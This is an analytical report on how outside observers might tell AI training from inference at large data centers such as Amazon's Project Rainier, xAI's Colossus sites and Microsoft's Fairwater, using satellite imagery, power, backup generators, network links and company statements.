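Such checks are worthwhile because company statements can be imprecise even when nobody is trying to mislead. In its announcement, Amazon gave "nearly half a million" chips as the total for Project Rainier, which it said was spread over several data centers, while Garman gave about the same number for Indiana alone. Amazon also described Rainier as tens of thousands of connected "UltraServers" with 64 chips each, but half a million chips would fill only about 7,800.

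Sources also disagree about when Claude began running on a million Trainium2 chips. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported on October 29 that it already had, while Amazon expected this by the end of the year. Amazon's date fits the outside estimates better. Epoch AI estimates that there were about 700,000 Trainium2 chips in Indiana at the end of 2025 and about 200,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's Mississippi site. If the Mississippi chips were also Trainium2s for Anthropic, they numbered about 300,000, for a total of about a million.

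### Who the tenant is

The last piece of evidence was the name of the tenant. A data center's owner, its operator, the owner of its chips and the user of those chips can be four different parties. At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. At Stargate Abilene, the developer Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so an observer who knew only the builder would not have known which AI company the site served.

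Even knowing who owns a site's chips may not tell an observer who uses them. Google rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic, a competitor of Google DeepMind, so Anthropic could be using a hall full of Google's chips. Epoch AI names a chip owner at 86 of its 96 sites but a user at only 71.

Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or predominant user of Amazon's Indiana campus, because many reports say Amazon built it for Anthropic. At least one industry analyst says Amazon's Mississippi site also serves Anthropic, and Epoch AI considers exclusive use likely there, but less obvious than in Indiana.

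A tenant may announce one lease but not another, so a site with no named tenant may still be used by an AI developer. stol.it's *Anthropic schließt Milliarden-Deal mit Nvidia-Partner* describes a contract for Anthropic at a site of about 350 megawatts that the data center operator Hut 8 is developing. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and the companies did not comment at first. A week earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would spend $45 billion on renting capacity in West Virginia.

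### What a single large tenant implies

A very large training run is more feasible on a campus with a single tenant than on one shared by hundreds of cloud customers, because one organization can put all the chips to work on the same job. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had about 470,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using 1.19 million in all, with a 90 percent interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. The campus had about 40 percent of Anthropic's computing capacity, or between 27 and 56 percent across that interval. It would be an obvious place for Anthropic to put as many chips as it could on one run.

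But AI developers use much of their computing capacity for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its capacity about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025. In 2024, most of OpenAI's R&D computing went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. If both proportions held in the same year, final training runs would take less than a quarter of the total. Anthropic leaned more toward research, with research and training together making up most of its computing expenses in 2025. These figures are averages for whole companies, and a developer could still concentrate its final training runs at one site.

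Anthropic also may not control all the chips it is named as using. AWS sells access to Claude to more than 100,000 customers through its Bedrock service. Anthropic pays for the chips behind these sales, so Epoch AI counts them as Anthropic's, but Anthropic may not be able to reassign them to research or training runs. Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing capacity in 2025.

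### What Amazon and Anthropic say the site is for

Amazon first presented Project Rainier as a training machine. Lockwood's online notes on large AI clusters cite an Amazon page that called it the world's most powerful computer for training AI. When the Indiana campus opened in October 2025, Garman told CNBC, "This is running and training their models today," according to Geo News' *Amazon launches biggest AI data center in Indiana*. Amazon's announcement that month was broader, saying that Anthropic was using Rainier to "build and deploy" Claude, with workloads that included training and inference. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it used over one million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude", and called AWS its primary training and cloud provider.

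Both companies say that Project Rainier does training and inference. This is good evidence that some training takes place on its chips, but the description would be true whether 5 percent or 95 percent of them were used for training. Amazon also sells access to Trainium chips to other customers, so it has a reason to emphasize that a leading developer trains models on them.

The name "Trainium" doesn't show that a building is used for training, either. Amazon describes Trainium2 as built specifically for training, but in CRN's *AWS Trainium3 AI Is ‘The Best Inference Platform In The World’*, Garman promoted its successor for inference. A later variant, Trainium3SR, is specialized for generating model output, while Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* describes the coming Trainium4 as a chip for both uses. If an observer somehow learned that a hall was full of Trainium3SRs, that would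 be a real sign of inference, but the hall could still be part of a training system because reinforcement learning needs a great deal of generated output.

Albergotti reported that most of Project Rainier's chips were doing inference in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic used some of them for training runs in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when inference workloads increased. He names no source, and he is describing Rainier as a whole, which he says extends over Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. But his account is plausible, because Anthropic had good reason to put chips on inference during the day. It said in April 2026 that growth in consumer use had hurt its service, especially at peak hours.

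If Albergotti is right, these chips could have been training a model at midnight but not at noon. Anthropic would probably not want to stop its main training run every morning, so the evening jobs may have been smaller ones, with the main run on other chips. The Indiana campus's estimated IT power has more than doubled since then, and Anthropic may also have changed how it divides the work.

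## Colossus in Memphis: a site built for training and its other uses

An observer could mistake New Carlisle for an ordinary cloud campus, but could wrongly assume that Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, is used only for training. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus to develop its Grok models, and its owner describes it as a training cluster. In May 2026 the owner rented all of the first site, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, which said the capacity would help it serve subscribers. Satellite images of the site showed no sign of a new tenant.

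### Two sites built in a hurry

xAI saved time on Colossus 1 by moving into a former Electrolux factory. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work started in late April 2024 and the first 100,000 Nvidia H100s were running by September 2. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, gives the time for the first cluster as 122 days in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its stock market listing. Epoch AI's dates are about nine days apart from that, which is close. By July 2025 the site had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer B200s. Epoch AI counts these as 276,000 H100-equivalents, with 340 megawatts of IT power.

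SpaceX claims that Colossus 2 took only 91 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to February 28, 2025, and the first working cluster to about October 19, nearly eight months later. The 91 days would therefore have to start in July, when work on the site was well under way. xAI still built unusually fast, since SemiAnalysis counts six months for Colossus 2 and 15 for OpenAI and its partners to build as much.

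It managed this partly by supplying its own power. Colossus 1 started up on gas turbines, each the size of a tractor-trailer, according to E&E News' *Anthropic moves into Musk’s Memphis data center*. SemiAnalysis noticed that a picture of the Colossus 2 building showed neither turbines nor a substation. xAI had bought a former Duke Energy power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and put the turbines there, so an analyst who looked only at the Memphis building could have concluded that it had no power supply.

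The turbines show that xAI didn't want to wait for grid power, but a company could be in that hurry either to train a model or to relieve a shortage of capacity for its users. Colossus 2 also has a large battery facility, which can even out the power swings of synchronous training but would be useful to any data center that runs on its own turbines.

### How much rests on the owner's word

The best evidence of training at Colossus 1 is a company report from February 2025, quoted by Epoch AI, of "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs". If that means a single job, it was almost certainly training, because answering a chatbot query does not require 150,000 linked chips. The report is much weaker evidence if it means several jobs at once. The site certainly had room for a very large training run. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, half of what the site had that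 February. For Colossus 2, SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that Grok 5 "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II", as quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026).

Both statements come from the owner. A prospectus deserves more trust than a social media post, because investors can sue over false statements in it. But SpaceX's prospectus defines an "AI training cluster" as a system that provides computing power for "training and running advanced AI models", so a site used mostly to serve users would still meet the definition.

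SpaceX had a lot of inference to run. About 117 million people used Grok's AI features in March 2026, and its image generator was producing about 10 billion images a month, or some 3,900 a second. Some of this work may have run elsewhere, since SpaceX blames part of its losses on higher cloud computing costs, but very likely at least some of it ran on the company's own chips.

The chip counts also come from the owner. SpaceX listed three stages of Colossus 2 in the prospectus, and Epoch AI matched them to images:

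| Image | Chips added | "Compute power" so far, per SpaceX | IT power, per Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 110,000 GB200s | 210 MW | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 430 MW | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | At least 220,000 GB300s | Over 830 MW | 946 MW |

Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers. Each number in the last column is the one beside it multiplied by 1.14, Epoch AI's usual allowance for equipment outside the servers. The 946 megawatts are therefore SpaceX's own figure with an adjustment. Epoch AI used the images to check this figure, calculating from the cooling equipment that the site could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, and from the turbines about 900. These estimates are decent confirmation of the site's size, although another Epoch AI page has given 1,246 megawatts for the same place.

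Nobody outside the company has published a similar check on the claim that the chips work as one system. SpaceX says it was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". The 1.0 gigawatt it reports for March 2026 is the rated power of all the chips installed at both Colossus sites, whether or not they are in use. The claim therefore holds only if chips at the two sites can work together on one training run. Later reporting suggests they had trouble doing so.

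### A new tenant in the same building

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced on May 6, 2026, that the company would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, which it gave as over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts. Anthropic said this would "directly improve capacity" for Claude Pro and Max subscribers. According to Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Musk wrote that he was comfortable with the lease because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

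Together these statements suggest that Colossus 1 went from training to serving. Tom's Hardware read the deal that way, but IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes the capacity as being for both training and inference. Anthropic's announcement doesn't rule out training. Anthropic raised its usage limits the same day but expected access to Colossus 1 only "within the month", so at least at first it must have served the extra requests from chips it already had. Once the new capacity arrived, Anthropic could have used it to serve subscribers, or moved them onto other chips and trained at Colossus 1, with the same benefit to subscribers.

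Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started using the site by June 1. It compared satellite images from February and June 15 and found no major changes except new solar panels next to the building. The larger changes came earlier, between September 2025 and February 2026, when xAI replaced all the air-cooled chillers with cooling towers and connected a third substation. In the middle of this work, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's working capacity by about a quarter. An observer who expected a new use to come with new equipment would have dated the change in use too early.

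Anthropic had probably been at the site for only about two weeks when the satellite took the June image, and if Musk is right, SpaceXAI may have stopped training there before February. The images are therefore better evidence that a change of tenant doesn't show in satellite images than that a change of use doesn't. Still, Epoch AI noted no sign in any of its images that training had ended. Measurements of the site's power draw across the handover might have shown more, but nobody has published any.

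Databases can also hide the change. In a table of record-setting data centers, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, about 20 months before the lease. The table apparently gives each site's current user beside its historical capacity, so a reader could easily mistake it for a record of who was training there in 2024.

Colossus 2 also has several users. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, a maker of programming tools. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two sites, according to the prospectus. Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to the passage that the newsletter robonomics quotes in *SpaceX*. The newsletter estimates that Google and Anthropic together rented about 205,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, or around 40 percent of an estimated 550,000 there. That would be nearly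 half of the 440,000 in Epoch AI's count. Both shares assume that Google's GPUs are at Colossus 2, which the quoted passage doesn't state.

The rented share has probably grown since. Anthropic's payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. SpaceX also rents capacity to the developer Reflection AI, and Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) compares its AI business to a cloud provider's. The rented share could also fall quickly, so an analyst's label for either site could be out of date within months. Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027, and Musk says he reserves the right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity.

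### Why a poor training site can be a good serving site

SpaceX may have had technical reasons to give up Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company had delays connecting the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. An aging network and a mix of chip generations worsened the delays. Both problems hurt synchronous training much more than inference.

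A signal in optical fiber takes roughly 80 microseconds to travel ten miles (about 16 kilometers). A delay of 20 microseconds is enough to slow the exchange of gradients within a cluster. Developers can design a training run to tolerate longer delays, but doing so takes work. In inference, a user who waits several seconds for an answer would not notice an extra 80 microseconds.

The mixed chips slow synchronous training because every chip must wait for the slowest one at each step. By Epoch AI's figures, a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If each chip gets an equal share of the work and an H100 takes one second, a B200 finishes in 0.4 seconds and then waits. All 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 would then work at the pace of an H100, and the site would deliver 230,000 H100-equivalents instead of 276,000, a loss of 17 percent. Engineers can recover some of the loss by giving the faster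 chips more work, but this complicates the software. For inference, the operator can run separate copies of a model on the old and new chips, so some users get faster answers than others.

One building can both train and run AI models, though not always equally well. Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on the same three families of accelerators, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. An operator can switch a hall from one use to the other mostly by loading different software.

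### Training runs that contain inference

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction further, because the model's many attempts at each task are inference. Only updating the parameters afterwards requires the exchange of gradients characteristic of synchronous training. The software then sends the new parameters to the chips that generate the attempts for the next round.

A rough calculation shows how much of the time inference could take. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. By that measure generation would be a quarter of the work. But chips are much less efficient at generating text, because they have to read the model's parameters from memory again and again to produce a few tokens at a time. Suppose they reach 10 percent of their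 peak speed when generating and 40 percent when training. Then the time per token is in the ratio

2 ÷ 0.1 : 6 ÷ 0.4 = 20 : 15

and generation takes about 57 percent of the chips' time. If the software also throws away half the attempts because they teach the model nothing, the share rises to 73 percent. The efficiencies here are only illustrative, and real ones vary with the model and the task.

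The chips that generate the attempts don't have to be in the same place as those that adjust the parameters. They need a fresh copy of the parameters from time to time, which for a hypothetical trillion-parameter model is two terabytes. A link of 400 gigabits per second could deliver that in 40 seconds. A site whose connections were poorly suited to synchronous training, as those at Colossus 1 reportedly were, could therefore still generate attempts for a training run elsewhere. Even if an observer could establish that the site did only inference, it might still be helping to train a frontier model.

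### How developers divide their computing

Judging by spending, final training runs use only a small part of a developer's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10 percent, went to the final runs for released models. The rest paid for things like smaller trial runs, basic research and generating artificial training data.

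Epoch AI's 2025 figures for Anthropic are based on reporting by the news site The Information. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on "training", which Epoch AI takes to mean all computing for research and development. Its revenue was about $4.5 billion with a gross margin of 40 percent, so providing the service cost $2.7 billion, all of which Epoch AI counts as inference. On these figures, the split was about 60 percent research and development to 40 percent inference, compared with roughly half and half at OpenAI that year.

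If final runs took 10 percent of research and development at both companies in 2025, they took 5 or 6 percent of all computing. This estimate is shaky because it applies one company's 2024 proportion to another year and another company. It also combines all the final runs of a year, and a decisive run would be only one of them. The true share could be several times higher in a year when a developer devotes much of its resources to one model.

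A small share of a year's computing can still be a very large run. Suppose a developer uses 6 percent of its annual computing on a decisive run that lasts three months. The run occupies about a quarter of the developer's chips during those months. If the developer has four equal sites and devotes one to the run, an observer who picks a site and a date at random has a one-in-four chance of picking the right site and a one-in-four chance of picking a date during the run, or about a 6 percent chance of both.

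Observers guessing where a frontier model is being trained would sensibly start with the newest and largest site, where the chips are all of one kind. This would have led them from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 at about the right time. But Colossus 2 was doing work for at least three users in the summer of 2026, and knowing that Grok 5 was in training there in May doesn't show which of its chips were used or for how long.

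A site whose user is unknown is less likely to be doing a final training run. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. If 6 percent of their share goes to final training runs, those runs use less than 3 percent of the world total.

### Inference-only chips and sites near users

Some halls are not interchangeable, although the argument so far assumes they are. The company Groq designs chips solely for inference. These chips store a model's parameters in small, very fast on-chip memories, which helps them generate text quickly but leaves little room for the gradients and other data that training needs. A hall full of such chips could not run the synchronous part of a frontier training run, so if observers could recognize one, they could rule it out for that work.

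Observers can't tell from a photograph whether a site's chips are built only for inference, because the racks are indoors and inference chips give off as much heat per megawatt as any others. Evidence would have to come from purchase records or company statements, as it did for the chips at New Carlisle. The evidence at Colossus suggests that its chips are not inference-only, because every chip that Epoch AI lists there is an Nvidia GPU that can both train and serve models.

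General-purpose accelerators may also be taking over some of the work of specialized chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. This suggests that newer chips are improving at inference faster than their peak speed is rising. Most of them can still train models, so the presence of chips that are good at inference doesn't show that a hall is used only for inference.

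A data center's location is easy to see, but building it near a chatbot's users saves them too little time to matter. Epoch AI calculates that even a data center on the Moon would add only about two seconds of delay.

The law gives developers a better reason to serve users nearby. Anthropic says that customers in finance, health care and government increasingly need computing in their own region to comply with rules on where data may go, and that its deal with Amazon includes more inference in Asia and Europe. If an American developer is renting a hall of accelerators in Europe, inference is therefore the more likely use, though the developer could still train on those chips overnight, when its European customers use them less. A location in the United States doesn't help an observer tell training from inference in this way, because American customers bound by the same rules can be served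 from Memphis or anywhere else in the country.

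## Microsoft Fairwater: building layout, backup power and links between sites

An observer could learn more about a hall's use from how densely the network connects its accelerators than from almost anything else. Slow links reportedly made Colossus 1 poorly suited to synchronous training, though it could still serve users well. But the network runs indoors and underground, so observers have to look for visible features that a builder would choose to suit the network. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta, Georgia, are good test cases for such features because Microsoft has publicly explained many of its design choices.

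The Atlanta site opened in October 2025 and had 636 megawatts of IT power by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the start of the first Wisconsin building to April 2026 and estimates its IT power at 369 megawatts. It projects 2,263 megawatts at the site in 2028, which would make it the largest planned site in the database. Both entries list OpenAI and Microsoft as "likely" users.

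### From the rack to the next campus

Microsoft fills its Fairwater halls with racks of 72 Nvidia GPUs. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), GPUs exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second within a rack and 800 gigabits per second between racks. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, described a one-petabit network between buildings at the Atlanta site during a tour recorded for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. The SemiAnalysis article *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) gives an outside estimate of over 300 terabits per second for the link between the Atlanta and Wisconsin regions.

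| Link | Capacity | Rough distance |
|---|---|---|
| Between GPUs in a rack | 1.8 terabytes per second | Up to 2 meters |
| Between racks in a hall | 800 gigabits per second per GPU | Tens to hundreds of meters |
| Between buildings on a campus | 1 petabit per second in total | Hundreds of meters or more |
| Between Atlanta and Wisconsin | Over 300 terabits per second in total | 1,100 kilometers |

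Network capacity per GPU falls steeply with distance. A GPU can send 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second out of its rack, roughly a tenth to a twentieth of the speed inside it, depending on how one counts the two directions. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that one hall holds 150,000 GPUs. If all of them sent data out of their racks at full speed, they would produce 120,000 terabits per second, which is 120 times the capacity of the campus network and 400 times that of the link to the other region.

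Developers arrange a training run to suit these limits, splitting each copy of the model across nearby GPUs and averaging gradients over the slower links. A serving job often doesn't need the slower links, because a rack that holds a whole copy of the model can generate answers on its own. At 100 words a second and six bytes a word, sending answers to a million users at once would take 4.8 gigabits per second in total, a tiny fraction of what one rack can send.

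Microsoft says that every GPU in Fairwater connects to every other. This doesn't require a cable between each pair, because switches pass the data along. In a standard two-level network built from switches with *k* ports, each lower switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for upper switches, so the network can join up to

*k* × *k*/2 = *k*²/2 GPUs

at full speed. With 64 ports this gives 2,048 GPUs, and with 512 ports it gives 131,072. A builder who wants hundreds of thousands of GPUs on two levels, as Microsoft does, therefore needs switches with a great many ports or a more elaborate design. An operator that only served models could buy much less equipment.

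Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Patel that the Atlanta building has about five million network connections. Guthrie added that it contains almost as much optical networking equipment as all of Microsoft's cloud data centers did two and a half years earlier. An observer might notice purchases on that scale in suppliers' order books, but not from a photograph of the roof. Baker and colleagues propose using network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, to see what the network carries. An inspector would need access to install them.

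### Two stories and short cables

The most distinctive visible feature of a Fairwater hall is its second story. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) explains that the Wisconsin building also networks racks to those above or below them, which makes the cables shorter than in a conventional single-story hall, where some racks are far apart. To build this way, Microsoft had to support the weight of the upper floor and find new routes for cables and coolant pipes.

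Shorter cables probably save little time. Light takes about five nanoseconds to cross a meter of optical fiber, so a cable 50 meters shorter saves a quarter of a microsecond, far less than the 20-microsecond queues known to slow gradient exchanges. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* argues that even tens of meters matter because these exchanges happen millions of times in each training step. Most of them would have to happen in parallel to fit into a step of about a second, so their delays would not simply add up. Microsoft also lists bandwidth, reliability and cost among the benefits of short cables. These benefits could appeal to an operator that mostly served models, although it would have fewer long cables to shorten.

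A two-story hall is at best moderate evidence of a tightly connected cluster, because operators have also stacked ordinary data halls where land is expensive. A single-story hall is even weaker evidence against training, because Microsoft has trained important models in less distinctive buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 in two halls of one building on a larger Iowa campus, using about 19 megawatts. They describe a later cluster in Arizona as about 130,000 GPUs in four buildings that Microsoft added over several years.

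Microsoft also does not reserve this kind of cluster for training. It says its planned data centers in Norway and Britain will use clusters similar to those in Wisconsin, and it describes the British one as supporting services in the UK. An observer who treated Fairwater's type of racks and network as a sign of training might therefore misjudge both sites.

### Power density and the buildings around the hall

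Analysts can calculate a building's power density without going inside. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a standard Fairwater GPU building uses about 300 megawatts in 800,000 square feet. Its power density is therefore about 375 watts per square foot of floor space (4,000 watts per square meter), or 750 watts per square foot of roof if the two floors are equally large. An analyst who knew only the roof's size and assumed the power density of an ordinary data center would badly underestimate the building's power.

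The estimate fits Microsoft's description of the racks. At 140 kilowatts per rack, 300 megawatts would power about 2,140 racks, or 154,000 GPUs, close to the analysts' figure of over 150,000. Such high power density is strong evidence that a building holds accelerators, but not that they are used for training, since a company serving a large model would want the same racks. Microsoft advertises that the rack processes 865,000 tokens per second, a speed that matters at least as much for inference as for training.

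Closely grouped buildings are hard to interpret because they can have different functions. The Wisconsin site opened with three large buildings on 315 acres, but only one is a GPU hall. Another holds storage and general-purpose processors, and its storage systems alone are five football fields long. The third, according to Lockwood, is the cooling plant, whose big fans led Epoch AI to its mistaken estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Multiplying the number of buildings by the power of a GPU hall would give a figure about three times too high.

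A very dense hall beside a storage building would suit training, since the GPUs need a constant supply of data. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the standard storage building at 48 megawatts, about a sixth of the GPU hall's power. But an inference service also has to store users' files and conversations, and ordinary cloud campuses have storage halls too. The pairing would be better evidence if analysts knew how much storage large inference sites usually have, though nobody seems to have published a comparison.

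Neighboring buildings may not have the same tenant. The data center company QTS built the Atlanta campus, and satellite images from May 2026 show two more buildings going up there. Epoch AI doesn't know whether they are for Microsoft. New Carlisle, which is part of Project Rainier, has 18 running buildings close together, and Amazon and Anthropic say the project does both training and inference. A compact campus makes a large synchronous training run easier, but operators also build compactly to save on land, substations and staff.

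### Fewer generators than the load would need

Training can restart after a power cut, so an operator building only for training might buy fewer backup generators. The Atlanta site seems to be an example, because Microsoft says the GPUs there have no on-site generation. Microsoft has also left out the usual backup batteries and the second power feed to each server.

But Microsoft explains this by the quality of the local grid and doesn't mention restarting training. It says the site can achieve "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning power 99.99 percent of the time for the price of 99.9 percent. That would mean 53 minutes a year without power instead of almost nine hours. Microsoft adds that leaving out the equipment saves its customers money and lets the site open sooner.

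By a rough calculation, the choice could make sense whether the GPUs are used for training or inference. Epoch AI estimates that the first Wisconsin building and its equipment cost $14 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $320,000 an hour. At 99.99 percent availability, outages would waste about $280,000 worth of computing time a year, plus the cost of restarting. Generators for several hundred megawatts would almost certainly cost more than that per year. A company serving users would also lose sales and goodwill, but it could limit these losses by sending requests to another site with spare capacity.

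Stantec's *Construction Permit Application (MKE16/17 Data Center) and Modification of MKE 3B Permit* (2024), prepared for Microsoft, lists 39 main generators of 3 megawatts each, or 117 megawatts in all, for the first data center on the Wisconsin campus. If this is the one Epoch AI calls Building 1, the generators could supply only about 32 percent of its 369 megawatts of IT power, and about 26 percent of its total demand using Epoch AI's default allowance for cooling and other overhead.

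The generators may mostly support equipment other than GPUs. With the same overhead, the 48-megawatt storage building would need about 58 megawatts, leaving about 59 megawatts for pumps, controls and perhaps a small part of the GPU hall. This would match what Microsoft says about Atlanta, but it is inferred from the totals because the application does not assign generators to particular racks.

Low backup capacity seems to be part of the design in Wisconsin, rather than a result of generators arriving late, because a later plan for the same campus had a similar ratio of backup power to load. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described two buildings of over 600 megawatts each, with twice as many generators per building as a standard Fairwater, or 156 in total. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, reported a proposal for about 150 generators at a third data center. If these were also 3-megawatt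 machines, they would supply about 450 megawatts for a load of at least 1,200. Microsoft has since replaced this plan with one for nine buildings.

An analyst needs to know a site's load, as well as its generator count, to tell whether its backup power falls short. One Project Rainier site has plans for 238 diesel generators. According to WyoFile, Microsoft proposed 128 for new facilities near Cheyenne, Wyoming. *Residents plead with DNR to deny Port Washington data center air pollution* (Redman, 2026) reports 45 for an AI data center that the company Vantage wants to build in Wisconsin, and Planet Detroit (2026) reports 15 for a site in Michigan. If each generator supplied 3 megawatts, these sets would supply 714, 384, 135 and 45 megawatts. But the sites differ in size, and their generators may differ too. Rainier shows that a large set of generators doesn't rule out training.

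Air pollution rules can also lead a developer to buy fewer generators, whatever the data center is used for. Stantec calculates that without limits on their use, the generators for the first two Wisconsin data centers could emit more than 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Microsoft agreed to limit their fuel and fit pollution controls so that the campus would stay below the threshold for stricter rules. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of diesel generators might reach such a limit after running for a few hours. Having fewer generators can also speed up permitting. The developer of the Michigan site credited its quick approval largely to the project's "minimum air impact".

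An apparent shortfall can also come from incomplete records. The Michigan developer received permission to start installing its generators about three months before the state issued the final permit, so an analyst who waited for the final permit could have missed them. Batteries or gas turbines can also replace diesel generators. A backup ratio of 30 percent is therefore only weak evidence of training. It is more useful for showing that estimating a site's load from its generators is unreliable, since in Wisconsin the estimate would be about 70 percent too low.

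### Fiber between campuses

Fiber routes between AI campuses could show that a developer plans to use the campuses together. Microsoft has built a dedicated network for this, the AI WAN (wide area network). Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, which increased the company's total by more than 25 percent in a year. A fiber mile usually means one strand over one mile, so if each cable holds hundreds of strands, the 120,000 miles may cover only a few hundred miles of ground.

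Some of this might be visible in construction permits or roadworks. But Microsoft says it had bought part of the fiber years earlier and repurposed it, which would leave no new trench to see. An operator can also increase a route's capacity without digging, by upgrading the equipment at its ends.

Inference sites are also linked to one another. Every large cloud company connects its data centers to copy customers' files and to keep services running when one site fails. The dedicated links suggest training more strongly because serving text needs so little capacity. By the earlier calculation, 300 terabits per second would be enough for about 60 billion people reading answers at once. No operator would build that much just to deliver chatbot replies, although it might want some of it to move training data, stored files or video.

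### One training run at several sites

Microsoft says it built the network so that several sites can train one model. Putting all the GPUs in one place would be simpler, but Microsoft could not get enough land and power at a single site. Mark Russinovich, a senior engineer at the company, says "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because others have not reached Microsoft's scale.

Google had already trained frontier models in several data centers at once. Its technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes synchronous training on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, spread over multiple data centers. In 2023, Google had also reported training its first Gemini models across data centers. Neither report gives the distance between the buildings, so Russinovich may be right about runs that cross half a continent. Even so, an observer who looks only at the largest campus could miss part of a training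 run.

A fast enough link would let a developer do this without changing the basic method of training. Each site would first average its own gradients, so that only one combined gradient had to cross the long link in each direction. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is 16 terabits. At 300 terabits per second, sending it takes

16 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.05 seconds

and the signal needs about another 0.006 seconds to travel 1,100 kilometers. If a step lasts one second, the exchange would slow the run by about 6 percent, or less if the software overlapped it with computing. For a model with ten trillion parameters, sending the gradient would take about half a second, which would be much harder to hide. These figures also assume that the run has the whole link to itself and that it works perfectly.

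Microsoft has not shown how well training across its Fairwater sites works. In its statements, it describes what the network enables but doesn't name a model trained at both sites. When Microsoft announced in November 2025 that the sites were connected, the Wisconsin GPU hall was about five months from operating, according to Epoch AI's dates. SpaceX reportedly had delays linking campuses just over ten miles apart, so a connection between two sites does not prove that they can train a model together efficiently.

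It also does not show that they will spend their time doing so. Nadella told Patel that the Atlanta site would also generate data and do inference, and that it would not run "only for one workload forever". In its first announcement about Wisconsin, Microsoft mentioned both training and inference, while Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* emphasized creating AI rather than just running it. Flexibility is a selling point for customers and training is a more exciting story for the local public, so the difference in emphasis is weak evidence of how Microsoft will divide the work.

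In an analysis published alongside its data center database, Epoch AI expected companies to keep training at single sites for about two more years. It calculated that the largest run would then need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents and that Fairwater would have twice that many. It added that a single site avoids the extra failures a long-distance network can cause. The main argument for spreading a run across sites was that a developer could use spare power wherever it was available.

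Epoch AI's current schedule weakens the case for training at a single site. It now expects Fairwater Wisconsin to have 889,000 H100-equivalents from February 2027 and to stay below 2.5 million until May 2028. A developer could train for longer on fewer chips, or use another large site. But if training runs keep growing at the pace Epoch AI assumed, the largest may outgrow a campus before its next buildings are ready.

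### Training with less communication

Some researchers have tried to remove the need for a fast link altogether. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each group of machines train its own copy of a model for hundreds of steps before comparing notes. The method works like this:

1. Every group starts from the same parameters.
2. Each group trains on its own data for, say, 500 steps, exchanging gradients only internally.
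3. The groups send each other the total change in their parameters and average it.
4. Every group applies the averaged change, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and starts again.

The groups communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary synchronous training. With one-second steps and a trillion parameters, each group would send 16 terabits every 500 seconds, an average of 32 gigabits per second. This is about a ten-thousandth of the estimated capacity of Microsoft's link. Any large cloud data center could have a 32-gigabit link for other reasons, so an observer would then learn almost nothing from the fiber between campuses.

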